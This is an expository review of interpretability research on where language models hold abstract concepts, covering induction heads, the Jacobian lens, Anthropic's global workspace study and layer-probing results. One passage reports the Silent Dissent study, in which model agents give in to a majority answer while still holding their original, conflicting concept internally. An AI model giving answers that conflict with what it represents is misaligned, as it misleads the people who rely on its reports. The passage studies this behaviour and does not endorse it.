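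Patel raised the same limit on his podcast for a vocabulary of 50,000 and called the result tiny. Douglas replied that later positions receive more than the token, because they also attend to keys and values that the model computes from the vectors at earlier positions. He guessed that models learn to store information about possible continuations in those keys and values, but said he didn't know of any paper showing this. If he is right, some of the information about wording is below the top layer, where later positions can read it.

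The 17-bit limit applies only to the chosen token. The vector that leads to it has to produce sensible scores for all 128,000 tokens, and hundreds of them could reasonably follow "The bird was". Spreading probability over many candidates might well take more active features than settling on one. So the limit removes the main reason to expect many active features in the last layer, but it doesn't show that there are very few.

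A second reply is that features combine. Suppose a model can express 1,000 concepts in 50 languages and 4 registers, such as formal and colloquial. That makes 200,000 combinations, but the model doesn't need a feature for each one.

| | Concept alone | Concept, language and register |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Features, if they combine | 1,000 | 1,054 |
| Features active at once | 1 | 3 |
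| Information needed | 10.0 bits | 17.6 bits |
| Features, with one per combination | 1,000 | 200,000 |

Specifying the wording this closely takes 77% more information but only 5% more features. The 54 extra features don't have to first appear in the late layers, because the middle layers already represent the language of the prompt.

There is reasonable evidence that real models work partly like this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could change the language while keeping the concept, and Dumas and colleagues got correct translations from vectors averaged over several languages. But the table also shows how much the result depends on the autoencoder. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* argues that sparsity leads large dictionaries to learn complex features, because one of these can fire in place of several simpler ones. A large enough dictionary could therefore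 find 200,000 features in a layer that really uses 1,054. The paper also points out that dictionaries with tens of millions of features have far more entries than there are words, so they aren't forced to find the basic elements of meaning.

Combining features takes little room in the residual stream, but the model still has to store the fact that "large" in French is "grand", because the features for "large" and "French" don't predict the letters or the token. Much of this information can be in the rows of the unembedding, which are weights and so take up no room in the vector. A late layer can then specify the next word precisely without a feature for every word, as long as the sum of its features fits one row better than the others.

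### Idioms, names and quotations

A concept, a language and a register don't always determine the exact wording. "Kick the bucket" and "croak" are both informal English for "die", and nothing in that meaning suggests the word "bucket". Similarly, you couldn't derive the name "Paul Chambers" from a description of the jazz bassist, and changing a single word of a quotation makes it wrong even if the meaning stays the same.

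A model can handle such cases by learning a separate feature for each item. This makes the dictionary larger, and the argument from wording is strongest here. But the model still doesn't need many features active at once, because 10,000 idioms could have 10,000 features with at most one active in any sentence. Most of the difficulty is also in choosing the first token, as with "New York City".

When the exact words are already in the prompt, the model can also copy them. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy text in two ways, using largely separate sets of attention heads. Token induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copy it. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of the next word in the earlier passage, where the model has gathered the word's meaning, and copy that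 meaning. If the next word is "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", a token head attends to "w" and a concept head to "wing".

To find the concept heads, the researchers used activation patching on prompts with a repeated sequence of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens. They patched one head's output at the position just before the name and measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token, because a head that copies one token at a time should affect only the first. To find token heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the effect on the first of those tokens. The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked highly on both.

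They then replaced the output of the highest-ranking heads with its average, which removes whatever those heads would have copied, and had the model complete lists of ten words. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | much worse | largely unaffected |
| Copy English words | unaffected | unaffected |
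| Copy nonsense tokens | unaffected | fails |

Copying English words still works after either change because either set of heads can do it. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

After 32 token heads were removed, Llama-2 paraphrased text it was asked to copy. In a sentence from Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension, though it garbled the ending. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because doing so produced this effect without stopping the copying altogether. They compare the paraphrasing to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. One patient with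 the disorder read CANARY aloud as "parrot".

The paraphrased sentence was about as specific as the original. If exact wording were just a more detailed version of the idea, losing it should have made the copy vaguer. The model had kept the meaning and lost a separate source of information about the words. Token heads also don't need features specific to each phrase, since the same heads can copy text of any length, whether it's a password, a line of Nabokov or a string of nonsense. Copying from the prompt is therefore an exception to the argument that exact phrasing needs more features than a general idea.

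Separate heads also carry concept and language. Feucht and colleagues took the output of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word for "child" and patched it into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. Llama-2 then gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching a different set, called function vector heads, changed the output language but kept the concept. This directly supports the combination of features in the example with 1,054, at least for single words.

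The concept heads were mostly in layers somewhat before the middle. Token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers, which fits the idea that wording enters late. But the two ranges overlap, since one of the strongest token heads in Llama-2 is in layer 11 of 32, below a concept head in layer 13. A late token head can copy an earlier token only if the late-layer vectors at that token's position still contain it, so the identity of the input word must survive well past the middle.

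The experiments covered names, ordinary words and nonsense, but not idioms. A further experiment could test whether a model without its token heads copies "kick the bucket" as "die". If it did, the concept heads would be carrying the meaning of the whole idiom, as they do for a name of several tokens. If it wrote something like "kick the pail", they would be handling the idiom word by word. Neither result would explain how a model recites a quotation from its weights rather than from the prompt.

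Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to compare how much room meaning and wording take up. They added together the matrices that 80 concept heads use to transform their input and applied the sum to Llama-2's vectors, then did the same with 80 token heads. After the concept-head transformation, Athens minus Greece plus China landed closest to Beijing, and accuracy on such analogies was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The token-head transformation worked better for changes in spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which gives "dancing". Both transformations worked for making nouns plural, but only the token-head one worked for verbs, perhaps because a verb's plural form depends on agreement rather than meaning.

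Accuracy held up when the researchers reduced the transformations from 4,096 dimensions to 256. Both kinds of information therefore fit into about 6% of the dimensions, and I see no sign in these tasks that wording needs more dimensions than meaning. The test was easy, because the right answer only had to be the nearest of the words in the task, not of the whole vocabulary. The researchers also used whichever layer worked best for each task, so the result doesn't show whether wording takes up a larger share of the vector near the output.

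## Can a model hold an idea in its middle layers that it is not about to say?

Most of the experiments so far followed an idea that the model was about to put into words, such as "flower" before it wrote "花". If the middle layers only prepared the next word, an abstract state there would be little more than an early version of the output. An idea that stays in the middle layers while the model writes about something unrelated would be stronger evidence that they do more.

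*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic, reports cases where a model's middle layers held an idea it was not about to say. In one, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They examined the vector at "ook", a token inside "crookedly". Their tool returned words like "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery" at intermediate layers, and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers, the tool returned "edly", the next token, and the model wrote only the copied sentence.

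The concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. But mentioning it without telling the model to think about it worked nearly as well as giving that instruction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model can hold an idea it isn't writing about, but weak evidence that it follows instructions about what to think. The idea can also be something the model has worked out. When the researchers asked it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the later layers, and "seven" appeared in layers above those.

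### The Jacobian lens

The tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token, either now or later in the text. Suppose the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changed slightly. The final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones would change too, and for very small changes the relationship is linear. The matrix that describes it is the Jacobian. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand short texts:

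$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \geq t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

In effect, a single fixed matrix replaces all the layers above $\ell$.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to name a concept with how the model uses the concept in that text. Suppose one direction stands for "spider", and a small increase along it changes three token scores as follows.

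| Prompt | "spider" | "8" | "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal that spins webs | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Say how many legs that animal has | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice, with the spider as option B | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Multiple choice, with the spider as option C | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

A lens computed from the third prompt alone would label this direction "B". In the average across prompts, "spider" comes first, and averaging over a thousand texts would mostly shrink the incidental effects further. In practice, ten texts were enough for the J-lens to recover known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens or the tuned lens.

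The direction for a token at layer $\ell$ is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. The vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could produce almost any vector. The J-space therefore includes only vectors that are sums of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative strengths. The token directions resemble the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that each one is already labeled with a token.

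### From a third of the way up to just below the output

When asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply", Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five. As it counted, the lens returned "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which seem to track its progress. In the final few layers, the lens returned the next output token instead.

The researchers divide the network into three regimes, based on examples like this and measurements at every depth. They call the early layers "sensory", the long stretch after them the "workspace", and the last few layers "motor", because those layers drive the next output. They number layers from 0 to 100 however many the model has, so L38 is 38% of the way through the network.

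| Statistic | Before about L38 | L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens's scores (how far a few tokens stand out) | near zero | high | falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | about chance | high | falls back towards chance |
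| Share of the vector's dimensions that the token directions span | small | most of them | rises a little more |

The workspace covers more than half of the network and is centred well past the halfway point, at 0.65 of the network's depth. It begins well after the rise in intrinsic dimension that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found at about 0.2 in most of their models. It ends close to 0.89, where Wendler and colleagues placed the start of their "output space". The motor layers roughly match the last of the four proposed stages of inference.

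These statistics measure only some kinds of abstraction. The first shows distance from the next token, and the third shows persistence. High kurtosis shows only that the lens returns something definite. None of the four tests whether a representation survives translation or covers a wide class of things.

The researchers chose the upper boundary after looking at these curves, and they say they have no principled definition that separates workspace representations from motor ones. The next token sometimes appears in the workspace layers too. In some models the transitions are more gradual, and measuring only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

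Because all four statistics come from the J-lens, the lower boundary could be the depth at which the lens starts working rather than a change in the model. To check this, the researchers ran a test that doesn't need the lens. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

and gradually raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the vector at that position moved smoothly from country B to country A. From around L38 it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. The switch became sharper mainly between about L21 and L42, so L38 is near the end of a change that starts earlier. This is decent evidence that something happens in the model at roughly this depth, at least for the names of countries.

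### How much fits in the J-space?

The researchers estimated how many token directions are active at once by rebuilding each vector from J-lens directions. They added one direction at a time until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The typical number was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 throughout the workspace. Together, these directions explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random ones.

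At least in these terms, most of a middle-layer vector isn't J-space content. When the researchers compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features, at most about 15% of a layer's dictionary aligned with it, after excluding features that directly produce the next token. One aligned feature fires on phrases like "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", and its top tokens under the lens are "limits", "Limit" and "lím". Most of the features that didn't align seem to handle syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. Similarly, most of the variation in Yuan and Su's vectors followed the form of a text instead of its concept.

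Twenty-five active directions can represent fewer than twenty-five ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were among the lens's top 25 tokens at any given comma, counting all workspace layers together. At a single layer, the number was one or two. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't read yet. After the list switched to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

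The researchers interpret the animal words as representing the category. If so, the J-space can hold a general idea like "animal", but the lens displays it as many particular animals. This makes the J-lens a poor tool for testing whether the middle layers represent general concepts more than specific ones, because "raven" in a readout could mean a raven or could be one of the words the lens shows for "animal".

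### Does the model use what the lens finds?

To test whether an idea present in the middle layers influences the model's output, the researchers swapped pairs of concepts. They measured how strongly a vector points along the two concepts' J-lens directions, exchanged the two strengths, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. When the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

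Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps worked about 17 points of depth earlier than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". This makes it less likely that the swaps worked because the "ant" direction already contains a little of "6".

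The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. Only about 10% to 15% of that representation's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. When the researchers swapped the rest and also held the J-space part at its original values, the answer changed in only 6% of cases. A small part of the vector therefore seems to have most of the influence on this kind of reasoning.

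One representation can also serve several tasks. Replacing the model's representation of France with that of China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to fit China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, takes this as a sign of one shared representation, since changing a copy used only for capitals would have left the other answers unchanged. However, success varied greatly by subject. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for number words. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101.

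Another experiment separates using an idea from preparing to say it. The researchers wrote sentences that hinted at a concept. One hinted at France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and removed the J-lens direction for "France" from either the early or the late workspace layers.

| Direction removed from | Naming France when asked to | Saying "France" when asked to avoid it |
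|---|---|---|
| L38 to L54 | almost unchanged | about five times as often |
| L75 to L92 | less often | even less often than before |

The J-lens direction for "France" behaves like an intention to say "France" in the late workspace layers, but in the early ones the model needs it in order to avoid saying the word. This is the study's best evidence that a J-lens direction can do something other than push towards its own word, though it comes from only 63 items.

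#### Removing the strongest directions

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to near zero.

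Sonnet 4.5 kept many other abilities. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and choose among the options in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Later positions can attend to the tokens of a written step, so the model doesn't have to carry the intermediate result internally.

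The researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and that routine processing can do without it, but the tasks don't divide quite so neatly. Performance fell sharply on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, although both draw on stored facts. This may be partly because listed options make a question easier to answer with a damaged representation. The experiment also removed only ten directions per position in some of the layers, which is a much narrower change than deleting the J-space "entirely", as the Anthropic summary describes it.

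A more controlled comparison supports the distinction better, because every task used the same fact. After reading a Spanish passage, the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the first answer to "French" and the second from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. It must also have represented the language somewhere else, in a form the swap didn't affect. So an idea can be in the J-space while the model performs a task that doesn't use it there.

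#### The comparison with the brain

The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel that makes it available to all of them. The Anthropic researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. They also point out that the brain's way of sharing information depends on signals that loop back, whereas information in a transformer only moves up through the layers during a single pass.

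In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary invited by Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the study's finding in a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the study, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their commentary grew out of several exchanges with Lindsey in May and June 2026, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. That probably improved the report, but it makes the commentary closer to peer review than to an independent test. The argument about depth doesn't depend on whether the comparison with consciousness holds.

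### Planning a rhyme

To write a rhyming couplet well, a model needs some idea of the final word before it starts the second line. A 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues found such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break. The model then wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a line with a different ending.

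The J-lens gives a similar result in Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which suggests that the planned word was already influencing the words before it.

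A model can form a plan of this kind without computing anything purely for later use. "Fight" helps the model choose both the rhyme at the end of the line and "Prepared", the very next word. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for information that turns out to be useful later. With "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that doesn't help there but will help later. With "breadcrumbs", whatever is most useful for the current token is also what helps with later tokens.

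They separated the two by changing the training. If $L_{t'}$ is the error at position $t'$ and $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights as it uses them at position $t$, ordinary training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{t'} L_{t'} = \sum_{t'} \sum_{t \leq t'} \frac{\partial L_{t'}}{\partial \theta_t}$$

The terms with $t < t'$ train the computation at an earlier position to improve the prediction at a later one. "Myopic" training drops them, so each position is trained only to predict its own next token. If the model does almost as well without these terms, it can't have needed much pre-caching.

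Wu, Morris and Levine found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary text, their results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, although pre-caching became more important in larger models. Even those models were far smaller than today's Claude models, so the results don't show which explanation accounts for Sonnet 4.5 representing "fight" so early. The rhyme swaps don't show this either, since changing the planned word would change the line under both explanations.

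The breadcrumbs explanation fits the citrus experiment less well, because thinking of oranges doesn't help the model copy a sentence about a painting. But the experiment doesn't show planning, because no later token in the copied sentence depends on the oranges.

### Which layers can use an early idea?

Attention in each layer reads only what lower layers have produced, so an idea that forms in an earlier layer is available to more of the network at later positions in the text. In a model with 100 layers, an idea present after layer 38 is available to 62 layers at every later position, while one that first appears after layer 92 is available to only eight. The layer that reads the idea also needs some layers above it to use it.

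A chain of steps at a single position has to fit into the layers that remain, as in the question about the Colosseum's currency. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed the intermediate results appearing in order. The first, 21, reached the top rank at around L71, and 42 followed about eight points later, but the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

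The model seems to use ideas that are ready early. The researchers found that the attention heads best at copying J-lens directions from one position to another without distorting them are mostly in the first half of the workspace, where many layers remain above them. The MLPs also respond up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones, though the researchers tested the directions in isolation, and an MLP may respond differently when the rest of the vector is present.

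To see what the heads do, the researchers told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought in it and asked it to report what it noticed. While the model read the question, they added a direction for a word such as "lightning" to its vectors. The model wrote the word only when its reply reached the point of naming the thought. With the direction added at the best strength, it reported the implanted word in 54% of trials. Switching off the top 1% of these heads lowered the rate to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers didn't lower it. Switching off the top heads barely affected ordinary prediction, changing the top next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

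So information can stay at an earlier position until a later one uses it, and the model doesn't have to carry it through every token in between. This means researchers can't conclude that the model has lost the idea of lightning just because a readout at the current position doesn't show it.

### What the lens may miss

The J-lens can detect only concepts that are single tokens. When a question depended on the unspoken word "photosynthesis", the lens's closest output was the fragment "phot". The researchers therefore built the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that stop just before the word and averaged the model's vectors at that point. They then adjusted the averages to emphasize what distinguishes each word from the others. This lens detected "photosynthesis", and replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's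 nationality from Russian to German.

The J-lens got much worse as the hidden word grew from one token to four, while the template lens performed about the same. The single-token limit therefore comes mostly from the J-lens. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers.

Neither lens shows how ideas are related. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the spider has eight legs or that the model is comparing it with something that has eight. The middle layers presumably represent such relations, since the model needs them to answer many questions. If so, a ranked list of words leaves out one of the more abstract things those layers contain.

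#### Why early layers may look empty

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain why the lens might fail near the input even if ideas are present there. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer vector that follows from a vector $h$, over the current and later positions. If the vectors in a layer had a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the average Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$:

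$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Real vectors don't follow that distribution, and the layers above aren't linear. Yan and colleagues measured the errors from these two sources in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that both shrank in layers closer to the output. The lens is therefore least reliable in the early layers, where the Anthropic team found little content.

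Even an exact average can miss a strong effect. Suppose an output equals $x^2$, and $x$ averages zero. The slope is $2x$, so the average slope is zero even though $x$ completely determines the output. The lens could similarly miss an early-layer direction that raises the score of "France" in some contexts and lowers it in others.

Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reaches a related conclusion by treating the network as a dynamical system. He argues that the lens favours what he calls coherent features, which he compares to the directions along which small disturbances grow fastest. When he varied a feature's coherence in a toy transformer and a simple statistical model, the lens's response changed as the theory predicted. He takes no position on whether such features form a workspace. If he is right, the lens gives a biased sample of a layer's contents, and its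 results for the middle layers partly reflect that bias.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines whether the workspace survives in models that reuse their layers. It points out that the lens comes from the model's own computation and isn't trained to decode anything, so a failed readout at some depth can reveal something about the architecture. In the early layers of an ordinary model, however, a failed readout is still consistent with both explanations. The mixed-country experiment is evidence for a real change in the model, but it can't rule out sayable ideas in the layers below that change.

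#### An abstract idea that still has a name

The J-lens selects directions by their tie to possible words, so "abstract" in this research means something the model could say. The lens would miss an idea that never disposes the model to say any particular token, however general or stable across languages that idea was. The failure with number words is a small example of this problem. The model may handle small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it along directions that don't match the words "three" or "four", and the swaps don't distinguish between these possibilities.

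The middle-layer representations may also be tied to the words of one language. For the Chinese question about the opposite of "small", the J-lens in the intermediate layers returned the English "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese character for "long". This adds causal evidence to the earlier lens results, because the swap acted on directions defined by English words. But like the earlier results, it is also compatible with a concept shared across languages that happens to lie closest to English words.

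Yan and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about the phrase "not about to say". They split the average Jacobian in Qwen3-8B into the part that affects the output at the same position and the part that affects later positions. They used two scores. The first counted how many of the top layers already gave the correct next token, and the second counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate concept among the lens's top ten tokens.

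| Jacobians included | Next-token score | Intermediate-concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |

The lens built only from later positions was worse at both tasks, and the same-position lens found most of the hidden concepts. If those concepts were mainly things to say later, the later-position lens should have been better at finding them. Yan and colleagues had hoped to separate the two abilities, but they conclude that the two are more closely connected than expected. An idea in the J-space may therefore have much of the same form as a word the model is about to say, even when the model isn't about to say it. The work covers one model, and Yan and colleagues describe it as unfinished.

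The Anthropic researchers suggest why a model would work in a form close to its vocabulary. It can act only by producing tokens, and this form needs little translation for later layers or for the output. Receiving mostly text as input could have the same effect. If either explanation is right, models that also generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace that a lens made of word directions couldn't describe well.

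This qualifies the usual picture, in which the middle layers hold pure ideas and the last layers turn them into words. At least some of the middle-layer content that matters for reasoning already favors particular words. The most strongly favored word then changes in the motor layers, as when "orange" gives way to "edly".

### The lens on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of Claude models, so independent tests have to use other models. The method is easy to rebuild. *JLence*, one person's project on an Apple laptop, implements it for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When checked against directly measured changes, its Jacobians were off by about 1% to 2%. Such checks show that the code computes the right quantity, but they don't test whether these models have a workspace.

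Yan and colleagues confirmed that the lens can find unspoken intermediate concepts in Qwen3-8B, using the same six kinds of task as the Anthropic team. They averaged their lens over only 200 examples.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) tests more kinds of model and finds large differences between them. It studies groups of model agents in which some give in to the majority's answer, and uses the J-lens to look for the unspoken intermediate concept behind their original answer. The depth at which this concept becomes readable varies:

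| Model | Where the J-lens finds the intermediate concept |
|---|---|
| Two Qwen models | in intermediate layers, many layers before the logit lens does |
| Llama, when the other agents agree | from about layer 17, with the logit lens far behind |
| Llama, in agents that gave in | mostly in the last layers |
| Gemma | only near the output, at the same depth as the logit lens |

The text used to compute the J-lens probably isn't the cause, since using other text changed the readouts in each layer by only 0.01 to 0.05. But the J-lens could still suit Qwen's way of representing concepts better than Gemma's.

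In all of these models, the original concept was still detectable in agents that had given in, even when their earlier answer was hidden. An agent can therefore hold an idea that conflicts with the answer it gives. In Gemma, though, that idea became readable only near the output, so the result is evidence that Gemma holds unspoken ideas, but not that it holds them in its middle layers.

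## Where does the claim about the middle layers fail?

Some results in earlier sections already conflict with parts of the claim. Yuan and Su found that vectors in Mistral-7B followed the concept most closely a quarter of the way up, which conflicts only with the word "middle". Rizwan and colleagues found that layers near half depth were often worse than later ones at recognising sentences with the same meaning, which counts against the invariance version itself. Other studies add exceptions of both kinds, and at least one is relevant to the generality version. Some also raise doubts about what it means for a representation to be in a particular layer.

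### Abstract roles near the input

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on a simple pattern task. Each prompt contained one example that followed the rule ABA or ABB, then the first two words of a new example, and the model had to predict the third. The correct answer was "tree" after "lamp frog lamp, tree sock" and "sock" after "lamp frog frog, tree sock". A word's role (A or B) is abstract in the sense of invariance, because any word can fill it.

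To see which layers represent the role, a probe was trained on ABA sequences and tested on ABB sequences, then the reverse. The new example always used the same two words, in either order. Under ABA, "tree" is the right answer exactly when it has role A, so a probe can learn to detect either the role or the answer. Under ABB, "tree" is the right answer when it has role B, so the test shows which of the two the probe learned.

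| Layer (counted from 0) | Matches the role | Matches the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7–11 | 0% | 100% |

Li and Webb conclude that early layers represent the role abstractly and later ones represent the answer. But the two columns must add up to 100%, because the two labels are always opposite under the new rule. A layer that scores 0% for the role may therefore still represent it, since guessing would give 50%. Training a probe on one rule doesn't force it to separate the role from the answer, so it uses whichever is easier to read.

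The perfect scores in layers 0 to 4 are weak evidence of early abstraction because they also have a simpler explanation. The probe read the last position, where the word always has role B. There are only two possible words, so identifying that one is enough to know both roles. Li and Webb report that early vectors at this position grouped by word, whatever the rule.

Their patching experiment is much better evidence. They paired sequences that had the same third word, but in role A in one and role B in the other, then copied attention head outputs between the two sequences. At the third word, the effect on the answer was concentrated in layer 1 and came from three heads. These heads produced similar outputs for examples with the same rule, even when the words differed.

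So this model computes an invariant representation in the second of its 12 layers, at a relative depth of 0.17. This contradicts only the part of the claim that places abstract representations in the middle. The task needs few steps, because every word is a single token and its role depends on one comparison with earlier words. A two-layer version also learned to use abstract roles. This fits the earlier explanation that the depth of the rise depends on how many steps the model needs.

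Whether the model relies on abstract roles also depends on its training data. When each word kept the same role throughout training, the model solved the task without them. Swapping the roles inside the model then changed its answer in almost no cases, compared with 98% when any word could have either role.

### Fifty-eight properties of words in ten models

A layer pattern found in one model for one kind of meaning may not hold for other models or other kinds of meaning. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested this in *Where meaning lives*, using 58 properties of words, such as how common a word is, how pleasant people find it, and how quickly they recognise it. They tested five encoders, such as BERT, and five decoders, which are left-to-right language models. The decoders had 14 to 32 billion parameters and 24 to 64 layers.

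They obtained each word's vectors in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and from an average over 50 natural sentences. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the property on random sets of 4,000 words. Their score, called selectivity, is

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

where $R^2_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of variation that the probe explains in words it hasn't seen, and $R^2_{\text{rand}}$ is the same measure after shuffling the property's values among the words.

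The last layer did not have the highest selectivity for any property in any model. In the decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in only 0.86% of cases. This is strong evidence that the last layers are a poor place to read these properties with a linear probe.

These results are much weaker evidence for the middle layers. When the model saw the word in context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network. Words shown alone gave sharper and later peaks, so the peak's apparent location depended on how the researchers obtained the vectors. The pattern also differed between models. Qwen3-32B had a sharp peak in the middle, while RoBERTa, an encoder, had a broad plateau.

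The result for encoders depends on which score is used. The best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 7.4% of cases by selectivity, but in 29.7% by the probe's uncorrected $R^2$. Selectivity subtracts the shuffled probe's score, which was always negative (−0.58 to −0.01), so it raises every layer's score, especially where the probe fits noise worst. For decoders, the best layers tend to be earlier by both scores.

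The order of the properties was more stable than their exact depth. To compare them, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed each property's average depth, weighted by how far each layer's selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer:

$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\Delta_\ell$ is the excess. Word frequency came early, while pleasantness and concreteness came later. When vectors were averaged over sentences, the rank correlation between the orders in any two decoders was between 0.58 and 0.94. Correlations between encoders and decoders were lower, down to 0.23.

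This study tests neither version of the claim directly. A probe that predicts how concrete people find the word "raven" doesn't show whether the vector for "raven" is itself abstract. But the results make it hard to defend the idea that models represent meaning at a single depth. The study used only English words, so it can't show whether the order is the same in other languages.

### One object, two objects, four objects

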